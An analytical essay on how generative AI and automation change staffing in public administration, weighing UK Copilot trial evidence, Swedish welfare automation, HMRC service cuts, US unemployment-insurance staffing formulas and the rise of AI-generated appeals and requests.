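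The people who answered the survey were also keener on Copilot than those who didn't. In any month about a fifth of licence holders did not use it at all, yet only 2% of respondents said they had never used it. If everyone who skipped the survey saved nothing, the average drops from 26 minutes to about 9. That assumption is extreme, since many of them did use Copilot, and the average for all 20,000 is likely to be between those two figures.

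A bigger gap in the data for studying routine work is that administrative assistants, the most junior grade, gave 14 of the 7,115 answers. The trial's evidence is mostly about people who write documents and go to meetings.

The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covered the same software in the same months but measured time savings more carefully. The department handed out 1,000 licences, about 70% of them to volunteers, and asked holders to keep a diary for a week, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. The analysts then counted the time spent as a loss if the person threw away what Copilot produced or did the task only because they had Copilot.

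These corrections cut the saving from brainstorming from 2.1 hours per use to 0.5, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours from generating images into a loss of half an hour. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times people recorded it gives roughly 600 hours across the 300 usable diaries, or about two hours per person that week and 24 minutes a day. Without the corrections, the total is more than twice as large. The 24 minutes is close to the cross-government figure of 26 but doesn't confirm it, because the cross-government survey asked only how much time people saved and didn't correct for discarded drafts or invented tasks. Also, only 32% of licence holders returned a diary.

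The usage records are another reason for caution. Licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions each over 63 working days, or just over one a day. For the estimate of 26 minutes a day to hold across all of them, each action would have to save more than 20 minutes on average.

Unlike the other two, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) had a comparison group. It surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot licences and 2,535 without, asking how long they spent on eight routine tasks, and adjusted for differences such as grade, age and job. Its headline estimate was a saving of 19 minutes a day.

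That number has two problems. The saving was 10 to 12 minutes before the analysts adjusted for people's interest in AI, and that adjustment alone raised it to 19. The department argues that enthusiasts would have spent longer on these tasks anyway, which is possible. But it measured interest by asking people, months into the trial, how interested they had been at the start, and it concedes that using Copilot may have influenced their answers.

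The other difficulty is that the 19 minutes seems to be an average saving per task, not a daily total. The department lists savings for eight tasks, for example 25 minutes on emails and 26 on searching for information, and their average is 19. Added together they come to 155 minutes, more than a third of the working day. Hardly anyone believes Copilot saves that much, including the users, most of whom put their own saving at under an hour. So the result is decent evidence that people with Copilot report spending less time on these tasks than similar colleagues do, but I would not compare it with the earlier figure of 26 minutes as if the two measured the same thing. It also doesn't cover the department's front line, because jobcentre staff got no licences.

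*Assessing Generative AI Value in a Public Sector Context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) is the smallest study but has the strongest design, a randomised experiment with 143 staff of the Central Bank of Ireland. Participants chose between answering questions about an insurer's long report and analysing a dataset. They first took a test without AI to measure their existing skill, and were then randomly assigned to work with or without a tool running on GPT-4o.

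On the documents task, people with AI took 33 minutes on average and people without it took 50. The AI group's answers also scored 17% higher from graders who didn't know who had used AI. People who scored in the lower half on the first test gained most. AI did best where the answer sat in one part of the report and worse where people had to gather it from across the report. On the data task, people with AI scored 12% lower, 32.3 out of 40 against 36.5, and were no quicker. Participants recorded their own times here too, but with a start, a finish and a 60-minute limit, those times were less open to wishful thinking than answers to a question about an average day.

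The data result is probably the most outdated finding in these trials, since current models write and run code to analyse a dataset. The documents result is likely to have held up or improved, but the saving applies to only one task. At that rate, someone who spends an hour a day reading reports would save about 20 minutes, and someone who spends the day on the phone would save nothing.

France has run a newer trial of a state-built assistant, with 10,000 licences between December 2025 and June 2026. DITP's *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (2026), the pilot evaluation by the behavioural science team of the government's public transformation directorate, covers how officials used the assistant, what they thought of it and what effect it had. In IGAS, IGF and IGA's *AI and the public administration* (2026), French inspectors criticise the state's method of valuing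 such projects because it leaves out indirect costs, the life cycle of a tool and whether it can be scaled up. Indirect costs can include the hours staff spend learning a tool. At the Department for Business and Trade, people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves to use Copilot were noticeably happier with it, and two hours is nearly a week's saving at 26 minutes a day.

### What people report and what observers see

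The Department for Business and Trade also checked its diaries by watching people work. Six people with Copilot and five without did the same short tasks while an observer timed them, and an analyst marked the results without knowing who had used Copilot.

| Task | Saving in the diaries | Observed time with Copilot | Observed time without | Quality out of 5, with and without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
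| Summarising reports | 48 minutes | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing emails | 12 minutes | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 and 3.5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 36 minutes | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| Making slides | None | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1 and 2 |

Eleven people are far too few for the exact times to mean much, and their tasks differed from those in the diaries, but the direction of the results is still informative. Both the diaries and the observations showed large time savings on summaries. Emails were better written but took just as long. The diaries showed over half an hour saved on data analysis, while the observed users were slower and made more mistakes. The observed users finished slides faster, but the slides scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, so somebody would have had to redo the work.

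People are poor at estimating the time needed for a task they did not do. Participants filling in the diary had to guess how long an email would have taken without Copilot. Most had volunteered for the tool, and they might lose it when the pilot ended. I would trust self-reports to show which tasks a tool helps with, but I would not use their time estimates in a staffing plan. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though it says it collected little data on this.

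An office that wants its own estimate can do better than most of these trials without much expense. It should use the case system's timestamps to record how long cases take for a month or two before the tool arrives. It should then give the tool to some teams chosen at random and count everyone on those teams, including people who never open it. The time measured should run until the case is finished, including checking and corrections, and someone who doesn't know which team did the work should mark a sample of it. Surveys are probably so common because they take two weeks, while a trial like this takes a few months.

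### From minutes to posts

Converting minutes into full-time equivalents is simple arithmetic. A civil servant on a 37-hour week works 444 minutes a day, so:

Full-time equivalents = number of staff × net minutes saved a day ÷ 444

"Net" means after checking, corrections and training, and "number of staff" means everyone, whether or not they use the tool.

| Where the figure comes from | Minutes a day | Share of the day | Staff needed to save one full-time equivalent |
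| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-government trial, as published | 26 | 5.9% | 17 |
| The same, if non-respondents saved nothing | 9 | 2.0% | 49 |
| UK job advert estimate, for posts that AI changes | 159 | 36% | 3 |

If all 516,150 full-time equivalents in the Civil Service saved 26 minutes a day, the total would be about 30,000 posts' worth of time. The advert study's count of removable posts is similar, at about 34,000, but it covers only posts where AI could do at least four-fifths of the work. The 30,000 is the sum of small savings across half a million people, which might not make any single post removable.

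If everyone in a policy unit of 17 people saves 26 minutes a day, the total is about one full-time post, but cutting a post would still be difficult. The person who leaves would have had about 35 hours of work a week left after using the tool, and the other 16 would have just under 35 hours free between them. The manager would have to split the leaver's work into 16 pieces of a little over two hours a week and give them to people who do other jobs. One might run the budget and another answer letters from members of parliament, while the leaver might have been the only one who understood fisheries. Each piece would also have to fit into short stretches of free time, perhaps nine minutes from arranging a meeting and the rest from a first draft. Savings also vary between people. In the cross-government survey, 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while over a third reported more than half an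 hour.

Large organisations can get round some of this over time. Across thousands of staff, a 2% or 6% saving gives a department some slack, and it can leave posts unfilled when people go and rearrange the work of those who remain. This is slow and means redesigning jobs, and managers can't work out how to do that from an average number of minutes saved.

Small time savings are easier to combine where many people do the same work from one queue. If 17 caseworkers share a queue of claims, saving 26 minutes each lets them process an occasional extra claim, and together those claims add up to one post's work without anyone having to take over a colleague's job. Savings are also easier to combine when AI takes over a whole task instead of speeding up parts of many. In the earlier example, AI could take over 7 hours of data entry a week from one caseworker. For 17 such caseworkers, that would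 be 119 hours a week, or close to three full-time posts before any time for checking, and the office could remove the task from everyone's job on the same day. British trials of office assistants have hardly covered that kind of work.

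## Finding out where the saved hours go

If AI takes over data entry for a team of caseworkers, the hours it frees can go to harder cases, more cases, checking the AI's output, other administration such as email and meetings, or rest. Governments usually promise that the time will go to harder cases. Handling more cases shortens the queue, if there is one. If the hours go to checking, the AI saved less time than it first seemed to.

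Staff may also use the time for work that nobody would have done without the tool. In the Department for Business and Trade's Copilot diaries, once such tasks are taken into account, the saving per use falls from 1.7 hours to 0.6 for data analysis and from 1.6 hours to 0.4 for editing documents. Some of the extra work may have been worth doing, but it used time that a manager might have expected to get back.

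An office can also appear to save time by passing work to the public. The Roosevelt Institute points out that benefit applicants who fill in online forms and scan their own documents are doing work that caseworkers used to help with. The office records a saving even if the applicant spends longer on the claim than the caseworker would have.

### Telling the uses apart

No single record is enough to tell these uses apart. An assessor needs the time diary and case log that help to sort an office's tasks, along with counts of the backlog and of errors, from before the tool arrives and again once staff are used to it.

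| Where the hours go | Time diary | Case log and backlog | Errors and appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harder cases | More time on interviews, disputes and appeals | More hours or contacts for each hard case | Fewer successful appeals |
| More cases | Little change in the mix | More cases closed per person, shorter queue | No change, unless staff are rushing |
| Checking output | A new block of reading and correcting | A gap between the machine's draft and the approval | More corrections before decisions go out |
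| Other administration | More email, meetings and reporting | No change | No change |
| Rest | Almost nothing, since few people will report it | No change | Perhaps fewer slips |

The last two rows look the same in a case log. A diary will show the administration, but hardly anyone reports resting on a form that goes to their employer. Overtime, flexitime balances and sickness absence are better evidence of rest.

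Suppose a tool should free a combined 60 hours a week for a team of ten caseworkers. The log shows them closing eight more cases a week at two hours each, which accounts for 16 hours. According to the diaries, checking takes 15 hours, appeals take 12 more than before, and email and meetings take 9 more. That makes 52 hours, and the other 8 may be rest, or the tool may never have saved 60. The diary figures are rough. With 400 answers, the 15 hours of checking could be anywhere from about 8 to 22.

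Averages from the case log can mislead because software usually takes the easy cases first. Say a caseworker works 160 hours a month and handles 100 easy cases at 36 minutes each and 40 hard ones at two and a half hours each. Her average is 69 minutes a case. Software then takes all the easy cases, and she fills the time with hard ones, 64 a month. Her average is now 150 minutes and she closes fewer than half as many cases, though she handles each hard case as fast as before. To avoid this mistake, the assessor should sort cases by difficulty before the tool arrives, using something the tool can't change, such as whether anyone disputes the facts.

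### What staff say they do with the time

Most published evidence on how public servants use the time AI saves them comes from surveys. In the Department for Work and Pensions trial of Copilot, 89% of 1,541 respondents said they had put the saved time into other work tasks, and about 60% said they had used it to improve the quality of their work or to plan ahead. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so these figures measure how many people used the time in each way, not how many hours they spent. "Other work tasks" could mean harder work, more of the same work, or email. In interviews, some users described taking on extra projects, and others described taking breaks they used to skip. A few said that checking Copilot's output had used up the time it saved.

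Checking doesn't always take longer with AI. Staff at the Department for Business and Trade said that about half of their Copilot emails needed less checking than usual, while 30% of slide decks needed more. But less checking doesn't always save time, because an uncaught error can lead to a complaint or an appeal. A handful of colleagues who worked alongside Copilot users but had no licence themselves told the department they had not noticed any improvement in productivity.

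The broadest survey comes from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. For *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in March 2025: 999 in the UK, 950 in the United States, 845 in South Africa and 568 across seven EU countries. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The questionnaire took about seven minutes and was in English in every country.

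People who sign up to such a website are probably more comfortable with digital tools than their colleagues, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. Over half the respondents worked in education or health. The survey is fairly weak evidence about tax and benefits offices, because 8% of respondents worked in legislation and governance, 6% in social welfare and housing, and 5% in economic and financial management. Respondents were also using the tools of early 2025, which were much less capable than today's.

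About 80% of people who had used generative AI said it made them more productive, and 67% said it freed time for more creative or enjoyable work. About 30% said it had increased what others expected of them. These are opinions from one point in time and don't include a count of hours. People can also agree that AI frees time for enjoyable work without having done any more of it.

The 30% figure combines very different regional results. More than half of the South African users reported higher expectations, compared with fewer than 20% in each of the other regions. South Africans made up about three in ten of the users but more than half of those who said expectations had risen. Over 70% of them also said that AI had changed the scope of their daily work, compared with around 40% of users elsewhere. Respondents were not asked whether the scope had become wider or narrower, or the work easier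 or harder. The South African respondents were younger than the others and included more supervisors and technology staff, which may explain some of the gap.

Another possible reason is that South African employers knew more about the AI their staff were using. About half of the respondents there said their organisation had adopted AI. In the EU, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted it. A manager who doesn't know about a tool can't reassign the hours it saves, so the worker decides how to use them. An employer that has bought the tool and heard that it saves time can raise its targets.

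Esnaashari and colleagues suspect that this is starting to happen. Health service staff in their 2023 survey thought AI could save them a day a week, which the researchers suggested might strengthen the case for a four-day week. The researchers now say higher demands may absorb the time instead, although few users worried about their job security.

Respondents used generative AI mostly for paperwork. Over 70% used it to write emails, and more than half used it to read or edit documents or to write reports. Working directly with the public was the least common use in every profession. The hours saved on email could still go to seeing more claimants, but the survey did not cover that. Some of those hours will go back into correspondence, since members of the public can use AI to write complaints too.

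### Discretion and automated decisions

Research on what happens to front-line staff when software takes over decisions began long before generative AI. Michael Lipsky, an American political scientist, called these staff street-level bureaucrats. He argued that they need discretion, the room to judge how a rule applies to a particular person, because no set of rules covers every case. Staff also use discretion to ration their time, since they always have more people than they can serve well. Lipsky expected extra capacity to go mainly into handling more cases, because better service attracts more demand and managers can count cases more easily than they can measure whether an interview helped anyone.

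In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described a move away from street-level bureaucracy, where an official meets the citizen and makes the decision. In what they called a screen-level bureaucracy, the official works through a computer system that structures the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the software decides ordinary cases and discretion passes to the people who design it. Zouridis, Bovens and a colleague argued in 2020 that automated decisions could end officials' discretion over individual cases, according to the summary in *Digital Discretion* (Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen, 2022).

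If Bovens and Zouridis are right, an office that automates its decisions should end up with fewer people deciding cases, and those who remain should spend their time on exceptions, appeals and the rules themselves.

### What happened to the caseworkers in Trelleborg

Trelleborg, a town of about 45,000 people in southern Sweden, was the first Swedish municipality to automate decisions on social assistance, the payment of last resort for people who can't support themselves. It began taking applications online in 2015 and added the decision software in 2017. The software followed fixed rules rather than using AI in the current sense, and it copied the steps of a caseworker whom the developers had filmed at work.

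A new applicant meets a caseworker in person and then reapplies every month. According to *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden's cities embrace automation of welfare*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, the software compares each online reapplication with the previous month's and checks official records such as tax statements. If the person's situation has changed significantly, it passes the case to a caseworker. The software decided about one reapplication in three. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen report from municipal figures that it fully handled 30% of digital applications and did at least some of the work on 85%.

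The OECD reports that handling time at Trelleborg fell from ten days to one. That matters a great deal to somebody waiting for rent money, but it shows very little about staff time, because a file that sits on a desk for nine days takes no work while it waits.

Kaun and Velkova found in *Sweden*, a country report on automated decisions, that the number of caseworkers in one unit fell from 11 to 3. They describe staff who had processed welfare decisions being forced to move to other parts of the municipality, so at least some of them kept a job with the same employer.

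The software can't explain all of this. If it had removed 30% of the work and nothing else had changed, the unit would still have needed about eight caseworkers. The software also did part of the work on other applications, which accounts for some of the rest, but Trelleborg had changed its rules too. It stopped asking applicants for proof of income and expenses, and checked about one application in ten instead. In 2019 it began requiring some documents from new applicants again, which presumably brought back a little of the work. It also moved social assistance from social services to its labour market agency, where other staff discuss job searches with applicants.

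When Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen asked what staff did afterwards, civil servants said they had more time for appeals, expert opinions and activity plans, which set out what an applicant will do to become self-supporting. Caseworkers still reviewed complicated refusals because the routine for these was unfinished, and they helped to develop it. Many caseworkers could now concentrate on helping people into work through regular meetings, interview practice and contact with employers. This fits both the official promise and Bovens and Zouridis's prediction fairly well.

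But the evidence for it is thin. The researchers interviewed seven people in the municipality, some of them more than once, and five of the seven were politicians or managers. They had no time diaries and did not interview applicants. Trelleborg's own reports show more people becoming self-supporting and lower spending on social assistance, but the researchers did not test how much of this came from automation. Nobody seems to have published how many hours caseworkers spent with applicants before and after.

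When the municipality of Kungsbacka introduced the Trelleborg model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left in protest, most of them for good. Their union representative told AlgorithmWatch that they doubted whether automated decisions were legal and feared that a service focused on getting people into work would miss other problems, such as the welfare of an applicant's children. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, so the social workers left over the reorganisation and what they expected to follow, not because software had taken their work. Headcount figures would not distinguish these departures from jobs lost to automation.

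### Whether the remaining work is better

The caseworker in the earlier example now has 64 hard cases a month instead of 40 hard and 100 easy ones. This work is more skilled, and she may prefer it, but it may also be more tiring. If a quarter of the hard cases end in refusal, she refuses 16 people a month instead of 10, with no easy approvals in between. Her workload is the same whether the office used the saved time to clear a backlog or to cut posts. Her work improves in the way governments usually mean only if her caseload stays at 40 hard cases, which gives her four hours for each instead of two and a half.

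About 65% of Copilot users at the Department for Work and Pensions said the tool made them feel more fulfilled, and users' job satisfaction was 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of similar colleagues without it. But these were head office staff with an optional assistant, and the department had not replaced their easy work with more hard work. They also answered the survey a few weeks before their licences were due to expire, when 77% were extremely interested in keeping them.

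Indiana's experience was much worse. The Roosevelt Institute, citing Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, describes how the state stopped having experienced caseworkers interview applicants and used online forms and a call centre instead. The new call centre staff could not handle complex cases, and application refusals rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. The case shows how a bad system can create extra work for staff, but it is weaker evidence of what happens when a system works and takes over only the easy cases.

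Automation can also make difficult work less stressful. A caseworker in Trelleborg said that she and her colleagues could concentrate on the rules instead of on applicants who might be disappointed, angry or threatening. Applicants learned the decision by text message or email. Some then took a refusal to the help desk at City Hall, where another civil servant printed it out and explained how to appeal, so at least some of the strain had probably moved to a colleague.

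Newer AI can help with disputed cases as well as easy ones, so it changes which work is left. A caseworker whose office uses it to draft refusals could spend much of the day approving drafts. This takes less skill than writing them but is still tiring, because she has to stay alert for occasional mistakes. She would also get less practice in the judgment she needs to catch them.

An assessor can check most of this from the number of hard cases per person, the hours spent on each, successful appeals, sickness absence and resignations, without asking staff how fulfilled they feel. If hard cases per person go up and the hours spent on each do not, staff have more demanding work but no more time to do each case well.

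## Calculating how many posts are still needed

Once an office knows how long a case takes with the new tool, a short equation gives the number of people it needs:

Posts = cases × staff hours per case ÷ hours per post

The number of cases and the hours worked per post have to cover the same period. If an office receives 2,000 claims a week, spends two staff hours on each and gets 40 hours a week from each caseworker, it needs 100 caseworkers.

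### The equation in official use

American states run unemployment insurance, and the federal government gives them money for the staff. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 18-22* (2022) contains the calculation for each state. For Connecticut, the department assumed that one person works about 1,815 hours a year, and the main lines for claims work were these:

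| Activity | Minutes each | Number in the year | Staff years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New claims | 22.0 | 91,271 | 18.5 |
| Weekly claims from people already on benefit | 1.2 | 1,505,303 | 16.7 |
| Decisions on disputed eligibility | 50.3 | 59,152 | 27.3 |
| Appeals | 169.7 | 11,354 | 17.7 |

In the top row, 91,271 claims at 22 minutes each take about 33,500 hours, or 18.5 years of one person's work. Giving each kind of case its own row is good practice, because a single average time per case changes as soon as software handles the easy cases.

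Connecticut needs almost as many people for the 11,354 appeals as for the 91,271 new claims. Weekly claims are the most routine work in the table, but if software handled all of them, the state would save only 16.7 of its 198.7 funded staff years, or about 8%. Another 77 staff years go to work such as management, technical support and the control of overpayments. The department bases that number on past staffing, so faster claims processing does not directly reduce it.

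The equation gives the staff the work requires, which can be well above the staff the budget pays for. For the 2026 fiscal year, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 15-25* (2025) put the requirement for caseload work across all states at 16,228 staff years. Expected funding covered 12,558, or 23% fewer. The department closed the gap by lowering the minutes it allows per case in most states, generally making the largest cuts in the slowest states. A tool that removed 23% of the work would therefore reduce the requirement to the number of posts already funded, and nobody would be surplus. That holds only if the minutes per case, which are averages for 2022 to 2024, still describe the work.

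How long a state can keep its savings depends on the same averages. If the method stays the same, a state that cut its minutes in 2024 would lose a third of those savings in its 2026 allocation and all of them by 2028. States also receive extra money each quarter for extra claims, but only while the extra claims last.

### Displacement, productivity and reinstatement

Economists usually follow Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) in dividing the effect of automation on employment into three parts. Displacement is the loss of work when machines take over people's tasks. The productivity effect adds work, because lower costs bring in more customers. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing,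 along with weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

In the posts equation, displacement lowers the hours per case, and the productivity effect raises the number of cases. Reinstatement adds hours to each case, or adds a new kind of case with its own line in the calculation.

The productivity effect is the weakest of these in a government office, because a lower cost per claim does not bring in more claimants. The number of cases can still grow if the legislature widens the entitlement, if people who had given up waiting come back, or if applying becomes easier. Even then, more cases lead to more posts only if the budget grows with them.

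Reinstatement does happen in government. Someone has to check the AI's output and handle appeals against its mistakes, and legislatures often give agencies new duties. But current AI can also do many of these new tasks, including much of the checking, so new tasks do not always require new posts.

### An office of 100 caseworkers

In the example office, 100 caseworkers handle 2,000 claims a week. Each claim takes 1.2 hours of routine work and 0.8 hours of non-routine work, the same 60:40 split as in the caseworker's week earlier. If an AI tool cuts the routine part to 0.7 hours, including the time staff spend checking it, a claim takes 1.5 hours. The office then needs 3,000 hours of work a week instead of 4,000, which 75 caseworkers can do.

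| Situation | Claims a week | Hours per claim | Posts | Non-routine share of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 2,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 40% |
| AI speeds up routine work | 2,000 | 1.5 | 75 | 53% |
| The same, but the office keeps everyone and spends the time on non-routine work | 2,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 65% |
| The same tool, and claims rise by a third | 2,667 | 1.5 | 100 | 53% |
| AI speeds up both kinds of work | 2,000 | 1.2 | 60 | 42% |

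The non-routine share rises from 40% to 53% even though a quarter of the posts have gone, much as in the earlier tax office example.

To keep all 100 posts busy at 1.5 hours a claim, the office needs 2,667 claims a week, a third more than before. A backlog of 20,000 old claims would supply the extra 667 a week for 30 weeks. After that, the office would again have 25 more caseworkers than it needs.

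The office could lose those 25 posts without dismissing anyone. If 6% of staff leave each year and the office hires nobody, 94 remain after one year, 88 after two, 83 after three and 78 after four, and the number falls below 75 during the fifth. Until then, the surplus staff provide about 55 years of one person's work in total, enough to clear a large backlog or give many claimants a longer interview. Young people looking for their first government job lose out, because the office advertises no jobs for almost five years.

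The last row assumes that AI also cuts the non-routine part from 0.8 hours to 0.5, by summarising files and drafting the reasons for decisions. The office then needs 60 people, and attrition of 6% a year would take more than eight years to reach that number. The task mix is almost back where it started, at 58% routine and 42% non-routine, so data on how staff spend their time would show little change even though the office had lost 40 of its 100 posts.

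The number of posts needed may fall below 60. The sorted week left the caseworker with 14 of her 40 hours of work, and at that rate 35 people could handle the claims if nobody checked the AI's work. With 15 minutes of checking for every hour the AI took over, about 51 people would be needed.

An office that only buys its staff a writing assistant should expect much less. *Can AI replace government jobs?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that time spent on writing tasks fell by about 12% in France's trial of its state-built assistant. Even if caseworkers did nothing but write, the office would still need 88 of every 100. Getting down to 75 or 60 requires software that reads the files and carries out steps of the claim itself. The strongest current models can do this if the office connects them to its records.

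The example also treats every paid hour as time spent on claims. If leave, training and meetings take a fifth of paid hours, the office needs 125 people before the tool and 94 after it. The percentage saved is the same, but a planner who forgets those hours will set the staffing level too low.

### What the budget holder does with the saving

If the budget holder cuts the 25 posts, claimants wait as long as before and still get 0.8 hours of non-routine attention, and the finance ministry saves a quarter of the caseworkers' pay. This is a reasonable choice for an office that already works well.

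The budget holder can instead keep the 100 posts and use the saved time to improve the service. If all of it goes into non-routine work, each claim gets 1.3 hours of that work instead of 0.8. The value of the extra time is harder to measure. Ledingham and colleagues estimated the value of freed time in the UK Civil Service at £5.2 billion a year, based on the salaries of the people whose time it was, which assumes the new work is worth as much as the old. They also had an AI model redesign the jobs, and 26% of the new tasks it proposed were strategic leadership, mostly in the higher grades, but a department can use only a limited amount of that. More time for disputed claims is easier to justify, though a finance ministry will want to see fewer errors or shorter queues in return.

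Claimants fare worst if the office cuts posts before the tool saves time. If the budget falls to 75 posts while a claim still takes two hours, the office can finish 1,500 claims a week, and 500 more join the queue every week. If the tool is a year late, 26,000 claims will be waiting. With the tool, 75 people can just keep up with new claims, so the backlog stays. Clearing it would take nearly 19 years of one person's work that nobody has budgeted for. If one in ten of the people waiting phones each week and a call takes 15 minutes, answering them occupies 16 caseworkers.

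HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, has made this mistake at least twice. In 2013-14 it introduced automated telephony and paperless tax returns, but demand for telephone advice did not fall. It still released 5,600 staff the next year to stay within its budget, and the share of call attempts it handled dropped to 71%, according to the summary in PoliticsHome's *The quality of service for personal taxpayers*. HMRC later said it had been over-optimistic and had left too little room for things to go wrong.

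The second round is better documented, in *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* (May 2024) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog. HMRC expected online services to take over much of the contact with taxpayers. Advisers answered 22% fewer calls in 2022-23 than in 2019-20, but the average call took 21% longer, rising from 11 minutes 24 seconds to 13 minutes 48 seconds, so their total time on calls fell by only 6%. Online services suit simple questions, which leaves the complicated ones for the phone, although the auditors also point out that more people now have several jobs or have become liable for tax.

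HMRC had cut staff by 9% by 2023-24 and, for budget reasons, needed to cut another 14% in a single year. The average wait for callers had risen from five minutes in 2018-19 to nearly 23. HMRC estimated that 72% of calls in 2023-24 came from its own delays and process failures, from people chasing progress or from customers' errors, up from 65% five years earlier. The early cut had increased the number of cases in the posts equation.

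HMRC then announced that it would close its Self Assessment helpline for six months, but withdrew the plan a day later. The National Audit Office called the cuts too aggressive and said HMRC should reduce staff once the benefits of a new service are demonstrated. Hours after its report came out, the Treasury gave the helplines another £51 million (Williams, 2024, *HMRC gets £51m to improve helplines*).

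These were websites and automated menus, and a current AI system could resolve many of the calls they couldn't. That makes the eventual saving larger, but it is no reason to count the saving before call hours have fallen.

### Whether AI also brings in more cases

Writing a formal complaint or an appeal used to take an evening and some knowledge of the law, but members of the public can now have a chatbot draft one in a minute. If enough people do this, the number of cases could grow by a third, which is the growth the hypothetical office needs to keep all its staff. Reports in Boston rose by 33% when the city introduced an app for requesting municipal services, a much simpler technology.

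Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (August 2026) collected the evidence so far on agentic flooding in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They define it as a surge in the volume or complexity of requests to a government service, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains the service. They count ordinary chatbots that can search the web as agents. More requests raise the number of cases in the posts equation, and more complex requests raise the hours per case.

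The researchers had AI models search 12 countries for affected services, and a person checked the results. Of 2,288 candidates, 84 cases in 11 countries qualified. Each had a plausible way for AI to make requests easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable source who attributed the change to AI. Government officials made that attribution in 58 cases. Requests became more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%, with half showing both. In 87%, AI made the text easier to produce, while a person still handled the rest of the process by hand.

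In some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, the caseload rose by 55% in 2025, and the courts largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. In the Netherlands, objections to official property valuations were among the more serious cases.

If appeals in Connecticut grew by 55%, similar to the rise in Germany, the state would need almost 10 more staff years. To offset that, it would have to more than halve the time it spends on each new claim.

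The study can't show how common this is. Schmitz and colleagues say their data support no causal or statistical claims, because they looked only for positive cases and included only those where somebody had publicly blamed AI. Only 25 of the 84 cases have figures for volume over time, and some of those series were already rising before ChatGPT. Officials notice AI most easily in long, polished letters, which probably explains part of the tilt towards complexity. For the same reason, the study misses surges that come through short online forms. Still, 58 separate official attributions to AI are hard to dismiss as coincidence.

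For a benefits office, the risk is probably greater in appeals than in claims. Nine of the 84 cases concerned benefits and social protection, compared with 19 in justice and legal services. The number of claims is limited by how often people lose their jobs, but anyone refused can now contest the decision at almost no cost. AI may also help people claim benefits they didn't know about. That would help them but make budgeting harder for finance ministries, because the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, for example, bases its benefit budgets on past take-up.

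More demand doesn't necessarily require more staff, either. Governments responded to the surge in 56% of the cases. In 21 cases they brought in AI tools, for example to spot AI-generated medical certificates in Brazilian disability claims. In 14 they made applying harder. Japanese authorities, for example, blocked some submissions to a public consultation by internet address. Schmitz and colleagues think such barriers could plausibly become the default because they are quick, but warn that they keep out poorer and less digitally skilled people.

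According to The Straits Times, Marieke Blom, chief economist of the Dutch bank ING, said of the Dutch plan that AI could reduce the number of people in government but also create new needs, and that more hiring had followed earlier cuts. Her point about hiring is probably the better guide to the long run because it doesn't depend on chatbots. For a staffing plan, it is sensible to run the equation with appeals at their present level and again with appeals up by half, and compare the results before giving up any posts.

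### When one human step sets the pace

Another argument for expecting fewer losses comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans argues that whether this happens, or fewer people do the smaller job, depends largely on demand. In the invented office, a claim that needed 10% of its old staff time would take 12 minutes, and 10 people could handle all 2,000 claims. The other 90 would have work only if somebody decided that claimants should get more than 12 minutes.

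Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, model jobs in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task can ruin the whole result. The name comes from the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a correct decision needs accurate records, a good interview and a sound reading of the rules, and the chance of getting each right is 90%, 80% and 90%. All three go right 65% of the time. If AI makes the records 99% accurate, that rises to 71%. Improving the interview then raises the chance of a correct decision by a tenth more than it did before, because bad records spoil fewer good interviews. The worker also has more time for the interview, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. They conclude that exposure scores, which add tasks up one by one, overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other.

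A law firm can sell better work to more clients, but a benefits office gains only if good decisions prevent later work. In Connecticut, ten more minutes on each of the 59,152 disputed eligibility decisions would take about 5.4 staff years. At 170 minutes an appeal, the office would recover that time if the extra work prevented 31% of appeals. That is a large share for ten extra minutes to prevent, although an office could limit the extra time to decisions that people are likely to contest. The equation also leaves out the benefit to claimants of getting the right answer the first time.

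Bottlenecks limit how far the number of posts can fall, but they don't keep it at the old level. If the law requires an employee to hold a half-hour interview for every claim and AI does everything else, the office needs 25 people however fast the software gets.

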